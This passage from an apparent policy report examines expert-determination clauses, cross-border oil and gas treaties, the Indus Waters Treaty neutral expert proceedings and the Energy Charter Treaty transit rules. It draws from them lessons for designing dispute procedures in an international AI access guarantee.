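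The High Court had reached a similar result over an oil field two years earlier. The owners had agreed to three recalculations of their shares, with an expert to settle any disagreements. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) reports that in the second recalculation, the expert used a different mapping program from the one in the contract. The replacement was almost equivalent, but the judge treated its use as a material departure, according to the case summary *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc*.

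The Veba decision can be defended, although Building's columnist thought that almost anybody in commerce would laugh at it. A court that had to ask whether the right method would have given the same answer would end up redoing the expert's work. But the rule is risky for drafters in a field that changes quickly. Suppose an AI access guarantee required a panel to measure the service with a named monitoring tool. If the tool was obsolete a year later and the panel used its successor, the losing state could cite Veba and call the finding void. It would be safer to define the question and let the panel choose the method.

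A court will disregard an expert's answer to a question that the parties never referred, as it would an adjudicator's. In Nylon, Barclays had put £250 million into hedge funds run by a former employee and had become a partner in the firm that managed them. The partners disagreed over whether they had to share the profit on Barclays' own investment. Their agreement sent disputes about the amount of a profit allocation to an accountant, who could also make a final ruling on whether a dispute fell within the accountant's jurisdiction.

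The judges held that a court always has the last word on whether an expert has the power to decide a dispute, whatever the contract provides. The accountant had no such power here because Burnell had not yet allocated any profits. The judges also thought it right to settle this before the accountant started, since a full determination made without that power would be a complete waste.

### What counts as a manifest error

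Some contracts make the expert's decision binding unless there is a "manifest error". The Court of Appeal considered this exception in February 2026 in a dispute about West Ham United's stadium.

WH Holding, which owns the football club, uses the London Stadium under a 99-year agreement with a public body called E20. It must pay E20 a premium on certain sales of its shares. In 2021 an investor acquired 27 per cent of the company in a deal with two linked parts, one of them a purchase of 187 shares for about £25.8 million, according to Solicitors Journal's *WH Holding Limited v London Stadium LLP*. WH Holding and E20 disagreed about the premium and sent the question to Terence Mowschenson, a senior barrister.

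Mowschenson gave a determination in February 2023. Two years later a High Court judge declared that it contained manifest errors and was not binding, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP* (2025). The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling on 23 February 2026, as CMS's *VAR* reports. The test, which RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* traces to Veba, is whether the mistake is so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, that nobody could reasonably disagree, so the judges could uphold Mowschenson's reading of the deal without agreeing with it. Local Government Lawyer reported that Lord Justice Phillips thought it arguable that the deal was a single transaction, as Mowschenson had found, and that the rest of the analysis followed from there.

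Manifest error is a high bar, but the dispute still lasted three years after the decision that was supposed to end it. Any exception gives the losing party something to litigate. An exception might do more harm between two governments, because a state that claims a manifest error may refuse to comply while the argument continues.

### A cost estimate that depended on the contract's meaning

A question can look technical and still depend on what the contract means. The High Court's *Apache North Sea Limited v Neo Energy Central North Sea Limited* (2023) concerned the cost of dismantling two North Sea oil fields, Forties and Brimmond. Esso, Shell and BP had sold their interests to Apache and Neo but remained liable by law for part of that cost. The buyers therefore had to provide security every year, according to a formula that comes down to

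security due = (dismantling cost × a constant) − (value of remaining oil and gas + security already held + tax relief)

Apache prepared the estimates, and if the sellers challenged one, an expert decided it. In the plan for 2022, Apache expected the fields to produce until 2037 and to need about £238 million of investment. In the plan for 2023, it expected production to end in 2026, with £9 million of investment. One reason for the change was that Apache had begun to include inflation in dismantling costs when it calculated the closing date.

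A petroleum engineer can estimate when a field will stop being worth running, but whether Apache could count this inflation depended on the contract. The expert's decision was binding except in cases of fraud, manifest error or "mistake of law", and the contract did not allow the expert to "interpret or construe the law". Apache argued that only a court could decide what the contract meant.

Judge Pelling disagreed. The expert could work from his own reading of the contract, and a court could correct any legal mistake afterwards. The legal point might turn out not to affect the figures, and the contract gave the expert 60 days in total, with no pause for a court hearing. This reasoning is persuasive, but it saved no time in this case. The sellers had asked for an expert in October 2022, and the parties put off the appointment until the court ruled in June 2023. The judge still decided the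 legal points because both sides wanted them settled in advance.

English law is less clear when a contract does not mention legal mistakes. A 1991 judgment treated an expert's reading of the contract as binding if the expert had answered the right question, even if the answer was wrong. In Nylon, Lord Neuberger doubted this. He imagined an expert who values the right number of shares but wrongly assumes that their owner cannot sell them freely. The parties presumably wanted the shares valued with the rights they actually carried, so the expert has arguably not done what they asked. The other two judges did not decide the point.

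| Wording of the contract | What an English court will correct |
|---|---|
| "Final and binding", with no exceptions | Fraud, a material departure from instructions, or an answer to a question never referred; legal mistakes are unsettled |
| Adds an exception for manifest error | Also a blunder that nobody could defend |
| Adds an exception for mistake of law | Also any wrong reading of the contract or the law |

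Lord Neuberger also suggested that an expert who has to take a view on a disputed legal point should say so, and should add what the result would have been on the other view. This would suit a technical panel, which might find, for example, that a recipient state lost access for 40 hours if the treaty required access to a named model, and for three hours if any model of similar ability was enough. A tribunal could then decide what the treaty meant without repeating the technical work.

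### The Frigg gas field

Oil and gas move through rock, so a well on one side of a boundary can drain the other side. Governments therefore often require companies to develop a shared reservoir as a single unit and divide the output according to how much oil and gas each side originally held. Engineers can't measure this directly, so they estimate it from seismic surveys and a few wells. Each percentage point in the split affects how much tax revenue each government receives.

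The Frigg field lies on the line between British and Norwegian waters. Meland recounts in *Expert agreement* that an estimate in January 1972 put 57 per cent of the gas on the British side. Total then drilled a dry well there, and the companies with Norwegian licences asked for a larger share. In May 1973 the companies on both sides agreed to let the consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton decide the split and promised to accept its conclusion. The British and Norwegian governments refused to be bound by it.

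| Estimate | Share on the Norwegian side |
|---|---|
| January 1972 | 43% |
| Elf and Total, September 1972 | 52–55% |
| Norsk Hydro, September 1972 | 65–66% |
| Core Laboratories, for Norway's petroleum regulator | 69% |
| DeGolyer and MacNaughton, before further drilling | 51% |
| DeGolyer and MacNaughton, final report, February 1977 | 60.82% |

Norsk Hydro and Statoil, which held licences only on the Norwegian side, rejected the 51 per cent figure and pressed for more wells. The French companies were satisfied with the interpretation, though they admitted it was very uncertain. They had licences on both sides, so they presumably had less to gain.

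The companies drilled four more wells, at about 20 million kroner each, and the consultants' estimate of Norway's share rose by almost ten percentage points. In a field of about 269 billion cubic metres, that is some 26 billion cubic metres of gas. If DeGolyer and MacNaughton had given a final answer by the original deadline of September 1974, it might have been wrong by that much. Instead the final report was more than two years late. Both governments accepted it, apparently in December 1977. (Meland gives the year as 1997, which is probably a misprint, since production had only recently begun.)

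Despite their refusal in 1973, the governments later accepted binding arbitration of the split in a treaty they signed in May 1976, before the final report. Under the *Agreement Relating to the Exploitation of the Frigg Field Reservoir* (1976), published by the Centre for International Law, if they had not agreed on the split within a year of the start of production, either government could take it to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both. They may have objected in 1973 mainly because the companies had chosen and instructed the expert.

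The treaty also covered the period before the split was known. Production could start using the shares the companies proposed or, if they proposed none, equal shares. Once the governments had agreed on the true shares, or arbitrators had decided them, later deliveries would make up any difference. Either government could ask for a review every four years.

This is close to "comply now, arbitrate later", except that nobody had to decide anything at the first stage. The arrangement was fairly safe because most of the gas would still be in the ground. If the companies had produced the first tenth of the field on equal shares, the British side would have received about 2.9 billion cubic metres too much. The Norwegian side could have recovered this from the other nine tenths, but lost access to an AI service is harder to make up.

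### The 2005 agreement between the United Kingdom and Norway

By 2005 the two governments were willing to let a single expert decide. On 4 April they signed a general agreement in Oslo covering future shared fields, so they would not need a separate treaty for each one. The text is in the UK Government's *Framework Agreement concerning Cross-Boundary Petroleum Co-operation* (2006).

Under Article 3.3, the companies propose the reservoir's geological characteristics, its total reserves and the method for calculating them, and the split. They also propose either to make the result permanent or to revise it on a set timetable. The governments count as having approved the proposal unless one of them objects within 60 days. If one does, Article 3.4 gives them another 60 days, or a different period they agree on, to resolve the matter. If they fail, a single expert decides under the procedure in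 Annex D.

The governments choose the expert together and agree on the terms of the appointment. The expert can be a person or an organisation, and must declare that they have done no work that could influence the decision, either for the two governments or for companies with licences in the area. They must also have done no work on the field, or for its licensees, in the previous two years, compared with FIDIC's five.

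If the governments cannot agree within six weeks, the president of the Institut français du pétrole, a French research institute, chooses between two candidates, one from each government. If only one government has put forward a candidate, that candidate is appointed, so a government that refuses to take part leaves the choice to the other side.

Both governments must promptly provide all the information the expert requests. Neither can meet the expert alone, and each must send the other copies of its letters to the expert. The expert has 12 weeks to give a preliminary decision with a full explanation. The governments then have eight weeks to ask questions and make submissions, and the final decision is due within another four. The large change in the first answer at Frigg is a good argument for a draft stage, but that stage makes the procedure slow. These steps can take 168 days, twice as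 long as a FIDIC board has, and the whole process can take 270 days from the objection, plus however long the institute's president needs.

The final decision binds both governments except for fraud or manifest error, and they must ensure that the company operating the field carries it out. Annex D does not name anyone to decide whether an error is manifest. In the West Ham case, courts could do this. Here, one government could try the agreement's other procedure, but the other could object that the matter belongs to the expert.

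That other procedure is the Conciliation Board under Article 5, which handles disagreements about interpreting or applying the agreement unless they fall under the expert procedure. Each government appoints two members, and the four choose a chair who is neither a national nor a resident of either country. The President of the International Court of Justice can fill any seat left empty for a month. The board decides by simple majority, and its decisions are binding despite its name.

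In certain disputes over pipeline charges, one government sets the charge, and the board considers only whether that government gave the other enough information and took proper account of the agreed principles. A host state that would never let foreigners decide whether a security threat justified a suspension might accept a review limited in this way.

Two other provisions help explain why the governments could accept so much. Neither government may normally let production start until both have approved the companies' agreement, so a deadlock costs both money, whereas in a cutoff dispute only the recipient state goes without the service. The governments' own agreement also preserves each government's powers in a national or international emergency. A host state would probably want the same exception, and could then use it to justify almost any suspension.

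### The 2012 agreement between the United States and Mexico

In February 2012, the United States and Mexico signed a similar agreement, the *Agreement Concerning Transboundary Hydrocarbon Reservoirs in the Gulf of Mexico* (US State Department, 2012). Under it, an expert can decide whether a reservoir crosses the boundary and how to divide its production. A joint commission of the two governments normally has 60 days to settle the matter first. The governments can ask the expert whether a reservoir crosses the boundary only if they have data from a well on each side, which avoids seeking a final answer based on very little evidence.

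| | UK and Norway, Annex D | US and Mexico, Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision | 12 weeks | 90 days |
| Comments from the governments | 8 weeks | 60 days |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 30 days |
| If a government will not help to appoint | An outside official chooses | No outside official is named |
| Stated exceptions to finality | Fraud and manifest error | None |
| Other disputes | Binding decision of a five-member board | Arbitration that apparently ends in a recommendation |

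The joint commission is supposed to arrange in advance how to appoint an expert. If it has not, each government names a specialist and those two choose the expert. A government could apparently block this procedure by naming nobody, whereas Annex D prevents this.

Article 16 also has a faster route. If the companies have not agreed on joint development, and the governments cannot agree how much recoverable oil and gas lies on each side, the expert must give a final answer within 30 days of being asked. The two governments accepted this deadline, at least on paper, even though the question is technically difficult.

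The two governments were apparently less willing to accept a binding decision on the law. Disputes about the meaning of the agreement can go to arbitration, but the arbitrators issue a "final recommendation", which the joint commission has 30 days to consider. If the commission cannot resolve the remaining issues, the dispute goes back to the two governments. The United Kingdom and Norway, by contrast, accepted binding decisions on both technical and legal questions.

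The agreement with Mexico contains two further rules that an AI access guarantee could borrow. While a dispute is pending, both governments must avoid any action that would foreseeably prejudice the implementation of the decision. Each must also give the expert the relevant information that it holds or has legal authority to obtain from its companies, so the expert may not receive company information that a government cannot legally demand.

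### How often governments have used these procedures

Public sources do not reliably show how often governments have called on an expert under either agreement. The proceedings between the United States and Mexico, including both decisions, are confidential except where domestic law requires disclosure. Annex D does not require anyone to publish a determination. The Frigg dispute is well documented, but it predates both agreements.

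Even a reliable finding that no dispute had gone to an expert would be hard to interpret, because governments have few occasions to use one. When the United Kingdom and Norway signed their 2005 treaty, their list of existing agreements covered only three shared reservoirs: Frigg, Statfjord and Murchison. The companies also negotiate first, and the governments then have 60 days to resolve the dispute, so only stubborn disagreements would reach an expert.

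Governments that know an expert will decide if they do not agree also have a reason to settle, as the parties did on Bunni's project in Dublin. But officials might equally avoid the procedure because they fear losing control of a valuable resource. The number of referrals does not show which explanation is right. Knowing what happened each time the governments disagreed would be more useful. It would count against the procedure if a field stayed undeveloped for years while neither government asked for an expert, and in its favour if governments repeatedly settled shortly before the deadline.

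The hardest question is whether a government would obey an expert who had just ruled against it. If states have not used the expert clauses in their treaties on shared oil fields, for whatever reason, that question remains open. The Indus Waters Treaty offers better evidence, because India and Pakistan have taken real disputes to a Neutral Expert under it.

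## The neutral expert under the Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan have taken two disagreements over dams to a Neutral Expert. The first was over the Baglihar plant, and India appears to have built what the expert allowed. India started the second, over the Kishenganga and Ratle plants, but stopped taking part in 2025, with Ratle still under construction and the expert yet to decide whether the design is lawful.

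India, Pakistan and the World Bank signed the treaty in 1960. India has the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin, and Pakistan has most of the water in the three western ones, which flow through Indian-held territory first. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but the treaty limits the plants' design. The treaty ensures water for 80 per cent of Pakistan's farms, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

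### Questions, differences and disputes

Under Article IX, a disagreement starts as a "question" before the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country. If the commissioners cannot agree, it becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can send a difference to a Neutral Expert if it falls under one of the 23 headings in Annexure F, which include the design of a new plant. Any other difference becomes a "dispute", which goes to negotiation and then, if either government asks, to a Court of Arbitration under Annexure G.

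| Stage | Who decides | Who appoints them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The two commissioners | Each government appoints one | Settled only if both agree |
| Difference | A Neutral Expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer | Both governments or, if they fail within a month, a person they agreed on earlier or the World Bank | Final and binding on that matter, including on a later court |
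| Dispute | A Court of Arbitration, normally of seven members | Each government appoints two; outside officials can choose the other three | Final and binding on that dispute |

The expert cannot deal with compensation unless both sides agree. Annexure F also does not provide for decisions that bind the parties but remain open to challenge, so a state gets nothing enforceable from the expert until the final decision, which it cannot appeal.

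If the commissioners disagree about whether a difference is on the list, the expert decides. Under Article IX(6), the steps that lead to arbitration do not apply to a difference "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert". *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025) reproduces both provisions. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, handles the paperwork for the current expert and the current Court of Arbitration but does not decide either case, although many news reports credit it with the rulings.

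### Baglihar, 2005 to 2007

In January 2005, while India was building the Baglihar plant on the Chenab, Pakistan asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert. The Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, in May, and he issued his determination on 12 February 2007.

Most of the argument was about how much control the dam would give India over the river. A run-of-river plant uses water as it arrives, but it needs a small store, called pondage, to produce more power when demand is high. The bottom of that store is the dead storage level. Gates and outlets below that level let the operator flush out sediment, but also empty and refill the reservoir, which Pakistan feared India might do at a harmful time.

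| Issue | India's design | What Pakistan wanted | Lafitte's determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondage | 37.5 million cubic metres | 6.22 million | 32.56 million |
| Spillway | With gates | Without gates | Gates allowed |
| Water intakes | 818 metres above sea level | Higher | Raised by 3 metres |
| Top of the dam | 844.5 metres | Lower | Lowered by 1.5 metres |

Both governments presented the outcome as a victory. Pakistan obtained about 16 per cent of the reduction in pondage it had sought. India appears to have built the plant to the revised dimensions and opened it in October 2008. Pakistan then complained that India had held back too much water when it filled the reservoir that August, and the commissioners settled the complaint in 2010.

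In the Baglihar case, India complied with a neutral expert's decision that went partly against it. Complying was fairly easy, because India kept the gates and most of its pondage, and the required changes were small enough to make during construction.

Lafitte's result stood, but later courts did not follow his reasoning. He read the treaty in the light of modern engineering practice and treated drawing a reservoir below the dead storage level to flush sediment as maintenance, which the treaty allowed. In 2013 the Court of Arbitration in the earlier Kishenganga case disagreed. It held that India could draw a reservoir down that far only in an unforeseen emergency, and that Lafitte's determination governed only Baglihar. The ruling did not apply to plants already in operation, so India lost nothing at Baglihar. The present court went further in August 2025, holding that India must follow the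 treaty's limits and not "ideal" or "best practices" standards of design, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025).

This seems a sensible way to handle an engineer's view of the law. The finding stayed final for the dam in question, so nobody had to rebuild it, but a legal reading that Pakistan considered wrong did not apply to every later project. The drawback is that each side then had a precedent it liked. India modelled its next designs on Baglihar, and Pakistan relied on the 2013 award.

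### Two requests about the same dams

The Kishenganga plant, on a tributary of the Jhelum, opened in 2018 and can produce 330 megawatts. Ratle, on the Chenab, is designed to produce 850 megawatts. India has put seven points about the plants to the expert, three on Kishenganga and four on Ratle. They cover pondage, intakes, low outlets, gated spillways and, at Ratle only, the freeboard, which is the height of the dam above the reservoir's maximum level. India says every feature complies with the treaty, and Pakistan disagrees on each one. Ratle's pondage would be 23.86 million cubic metres, enough to add or hold back about 276 cubic metres per second for a day.

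Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August 2016. India announced on 6 September that it wanted a Neutral Expert, and on 4 October it asked the World Bank to appoint one.

India argues that the questions about the two plants are engineering questions like those Lafitte answered at Baglihar, so an expert should decide them. It adds that Pakistan asked for an expert in 2015 and then withdrew the request. India also argues that once an expert is dealing with a difference, Article IX(6) rules out a court on the same subject. Pakistan argues that the plants are part of a wider disagreement about what the treaty means and how far the Baglihar and Kishenganga decisions are binding, which an engineer should not settle. Pakistan also requested a court before India requested an expert, when no expert was dealing with the matter.

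Both arguments are reasonable, and the treaty does not specify which request prevails. In October 2016 the World Bank warned both governments that pursuing two proceedings at once could seriously endanger the treaty, and on 12 December it stopped making appointments. India called the pause well considered, while Pakistan said it breached the Bank's duties and had no basis in the treaty. The pause lasted almost six years, although the treaty gives the governments only a month to choose an expert before someone else can.

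In October 2022 the Bank appointed the engineer Michel Lino as Neutral Expert and the American law professor Sean Murphy as chairman of the court. It acknowledged the risk of contradictory outcomes but said it had no role in deciding whether both bodies could validly proceed. India has never filled its two seats on the court, so the court sits with five members.

The court of arbitration and the neutral expert, Michel Lino, each had to rule on their own competence, and both found that they were competent. The court ruled on 6 July 2023, after considering objections that India had raised only in letters to the World Bank. India took part in the proceedings before Lino, who ruled on 7 January 2025 that he was competent to decide India's points, as India had argued.

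| Date | Neutral Expert | Court of Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | India's request, 4 October | Pakistan's request, 19 August |
| October 2022 | World Bank appoints Lino | World Bank appoints Murphy |
| 6 July 2023 | | Finds itself competent |
| 7 January 2025 | Finds himself competent | |
| 11 April 2025 | Refuses to seek a pause at Ratle | |
| 17 June 2025 | Refuses to suspend the case | |
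| 27 June 2025 | | Holds that India's "abeyance" does not end its competence |
| 8 August 2025 | | Rules on the general limits on dam design |
| 18 December 2025 | Refuses a faster partial decision | |
| 15 May 2026 | | Rules on how to calculate pondage |
| 31 August 2026 | | Holds that the treaty is in force and limits concreting at Ratle |
| July 2027 | Final decision expected | |

So far the two bodies have not contradicted each other much. The court has mainly interpreted the treaty for all plants, while Lino has to apply it to two. On pondage, the court held that India must use a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" forecast of how a plant will run, not one that inflates the permitted storage. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) describes this award as unanimous and without appeal. An engineer still has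 to determine whether the forecast for Ratle is realistic. Lino has invited both governments to comment on the court's awards, but only Pakistan has done so.

India can fairly object that this division of labour developed without its agreement. If the court was never properly formed, an expert who follows its awards is following a body with no authority over India. The overlap has given India a principled reason to reject rulings it might have wanted to reject anyway.

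An AI access guarantee could prevent this by naming one person to decide within days whether a claim goes to the technical panel or the tribunal, and by binding both to that decision. A poor decision would probably do less damage than six years without a decision-maker.

### What the expert could not order

The slow start mattered more once India began work on the parts of Ratle that Pakistan was challenging. Pakistan wrote to Lino for help between December 2024 and February 2025. It wanted a more detailed construction schedule and 45 days' notice of any change to it. Above all, it wanted India to promise not to start concreting the spillway up to 985 metres above sea level until 30 days after the expert's second site visit.

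India replied that these directions would amount to interim measures, which the treaty does not let an expert order. Pakistan relied on an inherent power to keep the process effective and on two paragraphs of Annexure F about the expert's procedure and facilities.

Lino sided mainly with India on 11 April 2025. His power to run the proceedings did not extend to the construction of the dam, so he could not require the promise, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). He warned that India might have to modify finished work, including concrete, if the design broke the treaty. He also recalled India's assurance in December 2024 that it knew a final decision would bind it. He ordered India to submit one document by 25 April, an updated schedule for buying the spillway and intake gates. India put the treaty in "abeyance" on 23 April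 and never sent the schedule.

Lino was probably right about the treaty's wording. A list of powers that covers procedure and facilities is a weak basis for halting an 850-megawatt project, and an expert who read it too broadly would have given the losing side a reason to reject the final decision. In principle, his warning also put the risk on India, which would have to pay for any alterations. But Pakistan worried that nobody would ever make them. The more concrete India pours, the easier it becomes to argue that changing the dam would be disproportionate to the breach.

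Unlike a neutral expert, a Court of Arbitration can order interim measures, under paragraph 28 of Annexure G. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order on Interim Measures* (2011), issued in the earlier Kishenganga case, barred India from building permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent the river from returning to its natural course, but let the rest of the project continue. India was taking part in that case and had appointed arbitrators.

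Under the treaty, a state can obtain a pause only if its complaint is before a body that can order one, however urgent the complaint is. The drafters may have assumed that an engineer would decide quickly enough to make a pause unnecessary. Lafitte took 21 months, and Lino is expected to take 57 from his appointment. A technical panel for AI that lacked interim powers would at least need quick access to a body that had them.

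### India's withdrawal

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

India then asked Lino in May and June to put the case on hold, since site visits and hearings were no longer possible. Pakistan objected that a state which starts a case cannot withdraw it without the other side's consent. Both governments told Lino that he had no power to rule on the abeyance of the treaty, so he did not. But on 17 June he refused to suspend the proceedings, because one party would then decide when the case stopped and restarted. India said in July and August that it would no longer take part.

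India left the expert's proceedings because, in its view, the whole treaty had stopped operating, including the procedure it preferred. Its objection to parallel proceedings does not explain its departure, since India had asked for the expert, had won the argument over his competence three months before the attack, and had told him that his decision would bind it.

Lino sends India every document and has said that it can return at any time. He also dropped the second round of written arguments and any further site visits, which India's absence had made difficult. In November 2025 he held a five-day meeting in Vienna with only Pakistan present. Pakistan's lawyers and engineers spoke for three days, and after a day's break they answered his questions on the whole record, including the written case India had filed in 2023. He then sent India the transcript for comment but received none.

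At that meeting Pakistan asked Lino to split the case. He would first decide on Ratle's outlets, spillways, intakes and freeboard by mid-June 2026, using an assumed dead storage level. He would then decide on pondage and everything about Kishenganga by the end of January 2027.

Pakistan's reason was India's construction schedule from February 2025. It showed concreting up to the crest of the deep spillway starting on 14 December 2025 and ending on 31 January 2027, with the upper spillway finished two weeks later. Pakistan called this a point of no return.

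Lino refused on 18 December 2025, four days after that concreting was due to begin. In his letter, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (2025), he explained that the parts of the design depend on one another and that pondage naturally comes first. If the permitted pondage is smaller, for example, the dead storage level is higher, and the intakes may have to move up with it. A partial decision based on an assumed level could overlook something. He thought gaining "a few months" did not justify the risk, and he found the press reports of faster work at Ratle vague and somewhat contradictory.

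The engineering argument is convincing, but later delays have weakened the one about time. Lino planned to give his final decision around 29 January 2027, about seven months after Pakistan's proposed partial one and just before the deep spillway was due to reach its crest. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, reports that he has since revised the timetable three times, most recently on 6 July 2026, and has drawn up terms of reference for modelling specialists. The decision is now expected in July 2027. If India keeps to its schedule, both spillways will have reached their crests about five months earlier. A partial decision would probably have been delayed too, but it might still have come in time to affect construction.

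Splitting a case works best when its parts do not depend on one another. A panel could decide whether a service had stopped without knowing why, but the questions in a dam dispute are harder to separate.

### The court's ruling of 31 August 2026

Because the neutral expert could not help, Pakistan applied on 4 March 2026 to the Court of Arbitration, which India does not recognise. The court held a three-day hearing in late April. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) records that India did not answer the invitation. On 31 August the court's five members unanimously issued an award on the status of the treaty and an order on Ratle.

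The court ruled that the treaty remains in force and that India's decision to hold it in abeyance has no legal effect. The treaty gives neither country the right to suspend it unilaterally, and the two can end it only by another treaty. Since India made no submissions, the court collected possible justifications from India's letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court's answers to them.

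| Possible justification | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| India's sovereignty | No rule lets a state suspend a treaty on this ground |
| Pakistan would not renegotiate | The treaty does not require either side to, and Pakistan had shown some willingness |
| Pakistan obstructed India's projects | The treaty allows Pakistan to object and to start proceedings |
| Pakistan supports terrorism | Even if true, this does not breach a treaty about water, and India has still been able to build its plants |
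| Population, energy needs, technology and climate have changed | These changes were foreseeable, not central to the original bargain, or not radical in their effect on India's duties |
| Armed conflict | None exists at present, and the treaty would survive one |
| A lawful countermeasure against Pakistan | The conditions are not met, partly because suspension disables the dispute procedure itself |

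The court's answer on terrorism is the one India is least likely to accept. The court held that the allegation that Pakistan had supported the attack was irrelevant to a treaty about rivers, and it did not decide whether the allegation was true. This is orthodox law, but it leaves India's actual grievance with no forum. India says publicly that it cannot go on cooperating over water with a state that it believes sponsors the killing of its civilians. Pakistan replies that a treaty its farms depend on cannot lapse whenever India makes an accusation. The treaty had survived several wars, and the court took this as evidence that the two countries had meant it to.

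In its order, the court held that it could grant interim measures to protect the proceedings before the Neutral Expert as well as its own. It barred India from concreting Ratle's dam wall and power intake above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, because reinforced concrete would be extremely difficult and costly to remove. It also required India to report any change in the construction schedule. If Lino decides on 31 July 2027, the limits on concrete will last until 29 October, almost 14 months after the order.

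According to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), the court refused two other requests, one to state that India was building at its own risk and one to order India to return to full compliance while the court considered whether the treaty was still in force. The measures it granted were therefore fairly narrow, and India could keep working below the specified levels.

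In this case, the parallel proceedings provided a power that the expert lacked, although the World Bank had feared they would produce contradictions. But the order came 180 days after Pakistan applied and more than eight months after concreting was due to begin.

### India's rejection and the position since

India rejected both rulings the same day. It said that the World Bank had set up the "so-called" court in breach of the treaty, that the court had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions, and that the treaty remained in abeyance. The Straits Times also quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the court's pronouncements would have no effect on India's projects. India has never appeared before this court or accepted any of its earlier rulings, according to The Week's *'No jurisdiction'* (2026). *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*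 (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that Pakistan welcomed the rulings and hoped they would help both countries resume work under the treaty.

Pakistan next circulated a letter about the ruling to the United Nations Security Council, and on 22 September India dismissed it as propaganda. By 10 October, India's terms for ending the abeyance had not changed, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). Naho Mirumachi, a professor of environmental politics at King's College London, told the magazine that the award carried diplomatic weight, and thought Pakistan was trying several ways to break the deadlock. Uttam Kumar Sinha of the Manohar Parrikar Institute, an Indian defence think tank, said that Pakistan's appeals could win it sympathy, which could bring aid and support from larger powers. Neither diplomatic weight nor sympathy prevents construction.

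It is not clear whether India has exceeded the court's limits at Ratle, because India controls the site and no longer shares its schedule. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about calling the order a failure, but it also shows that an order is of little use if outsiders cannot check compliance.

### What an absent party can still block

India's absence has not stopped either body from deciding, because the World Bank could appoint an expert and a chairman without India's cooperation, the court could sit with two seats vacant, and Lino could refuse to let one side suspend the case. Without these powers, India could have ended both proceedings by not participating.

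Evidence is harder to replace. Lino visited both plants in June 2024, while India was still cooperating, and he has its written case. But India is not there to correct mistakes in Pakistan's models or explain its own choices. Aaj News' *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the court noted India's failure to supply operating data from its dams. The court carried on without the data. A decision based on one side's evidence is more likely to be wrong, and the absent state will find it easier to dismiss. A panel for AI that routinely received copies of the service's logs before any dispute would depend much less on the host state's cooperation afterwards.

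Compliance also depends on India, the absent party. At Baglihar, India had taken part throughout, the changes were cheap, and the two governments were on better terms. None of these conditions holds at Ratle. Lino may approve much of the design, as Lafitte did, and India might then find it convenient to accept the decision while still calling the treaty inoperative. If he orders expensive changes to a nearly finished dam, India will have to decide whether it is still bound by its assurance of December 2024.

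## The Energy Charter Treaty's ban on cutting supply during a dispute

India could keep pouring concrete at Ratle partly because the Indus Waters Treaty does not automatically halt work when a disagreement begins. The Energy Charter Treaty, which governments signed in 1994 to encourage energy trade and investment after the collapse of the Soviet Union, automatically restricts what a state can do during a dispute. If the dispute is over oil, gas or electricity crossing a state's territory, that state must keep it flowing until a set procedure has ended, and a conciliator can impose provisional prices and terms.

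This ban is probably the closest existing rule to what a recipient state would want in an AI access guarantee. But no state appears to have used the procedure, and the ban does not apply to the country that supplies the energy.

### What a transit state may not do

The ban, in Article 7(6), covers "transit", which normally means carrying energy from one state through a second to a third. According to Stănescu, in *Article 7 Transit*, only the transit state and one of the other two need to belong to the treaty. During a dispute over "any matter arising from that Transit", the transit state may not interrupt or reduce the existing flow. It also may not let a company it controls do so, or require any company under its jurisdiction to.

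Under the last two rules, a government must restrain a pipeline company that it controls, but must only refrain from ordering an independent company to cut the flow. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 was an order of this kind. If an independent company cut the flow for its own reasons, its government would apparently not breach Article 7(6). But once a conciliator has set interim terms, Article 7(7) requires the government to make even independent companies follow them.

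The ban applies automatically when a dispute arises, without any state having to apply for it. The state that controls the pipeline therefore bears the burden of waiting for a resolution. This is tolerable for a transit state because it still receives fees, even if it thinks they are too low.

### Why the conciliator can bind the parties

The negotiators' draft of January 1992 first gave conciliation to the treaty's governing council, where the member governments sit. Some countries objected that the council was purely political and wanted a binding decision instead, according to the Energy Charter Conference's *Commentary to the Rules Concerning the Conduct of Conciliation of Transit Disputes* (2016), an official guide that does not bind conciliators. Sidney Fremantle, the British official who chaired the working group, added that the delegates would probably need rather special expertise.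 The negotiators eventually chose a single conciliator, whom the organisation's Secretary General appoints. Norway did not want to leave such a powerful appointment to one official, so the Secretary General must first consult the states concerned.

In February 1993 Poland proposed conciliation followed, if necessary, by arbitration with clear time limits. Russia, Belarus and Hungary supported the idea and nobody opposed it. The next draft kept a binding second stage but left out the word "arbitration", which Fremantle thought might cause confusion when the decision was only interim. The conciliator can fix temporary tariffs and conditions but cannot make a final ruling on them.

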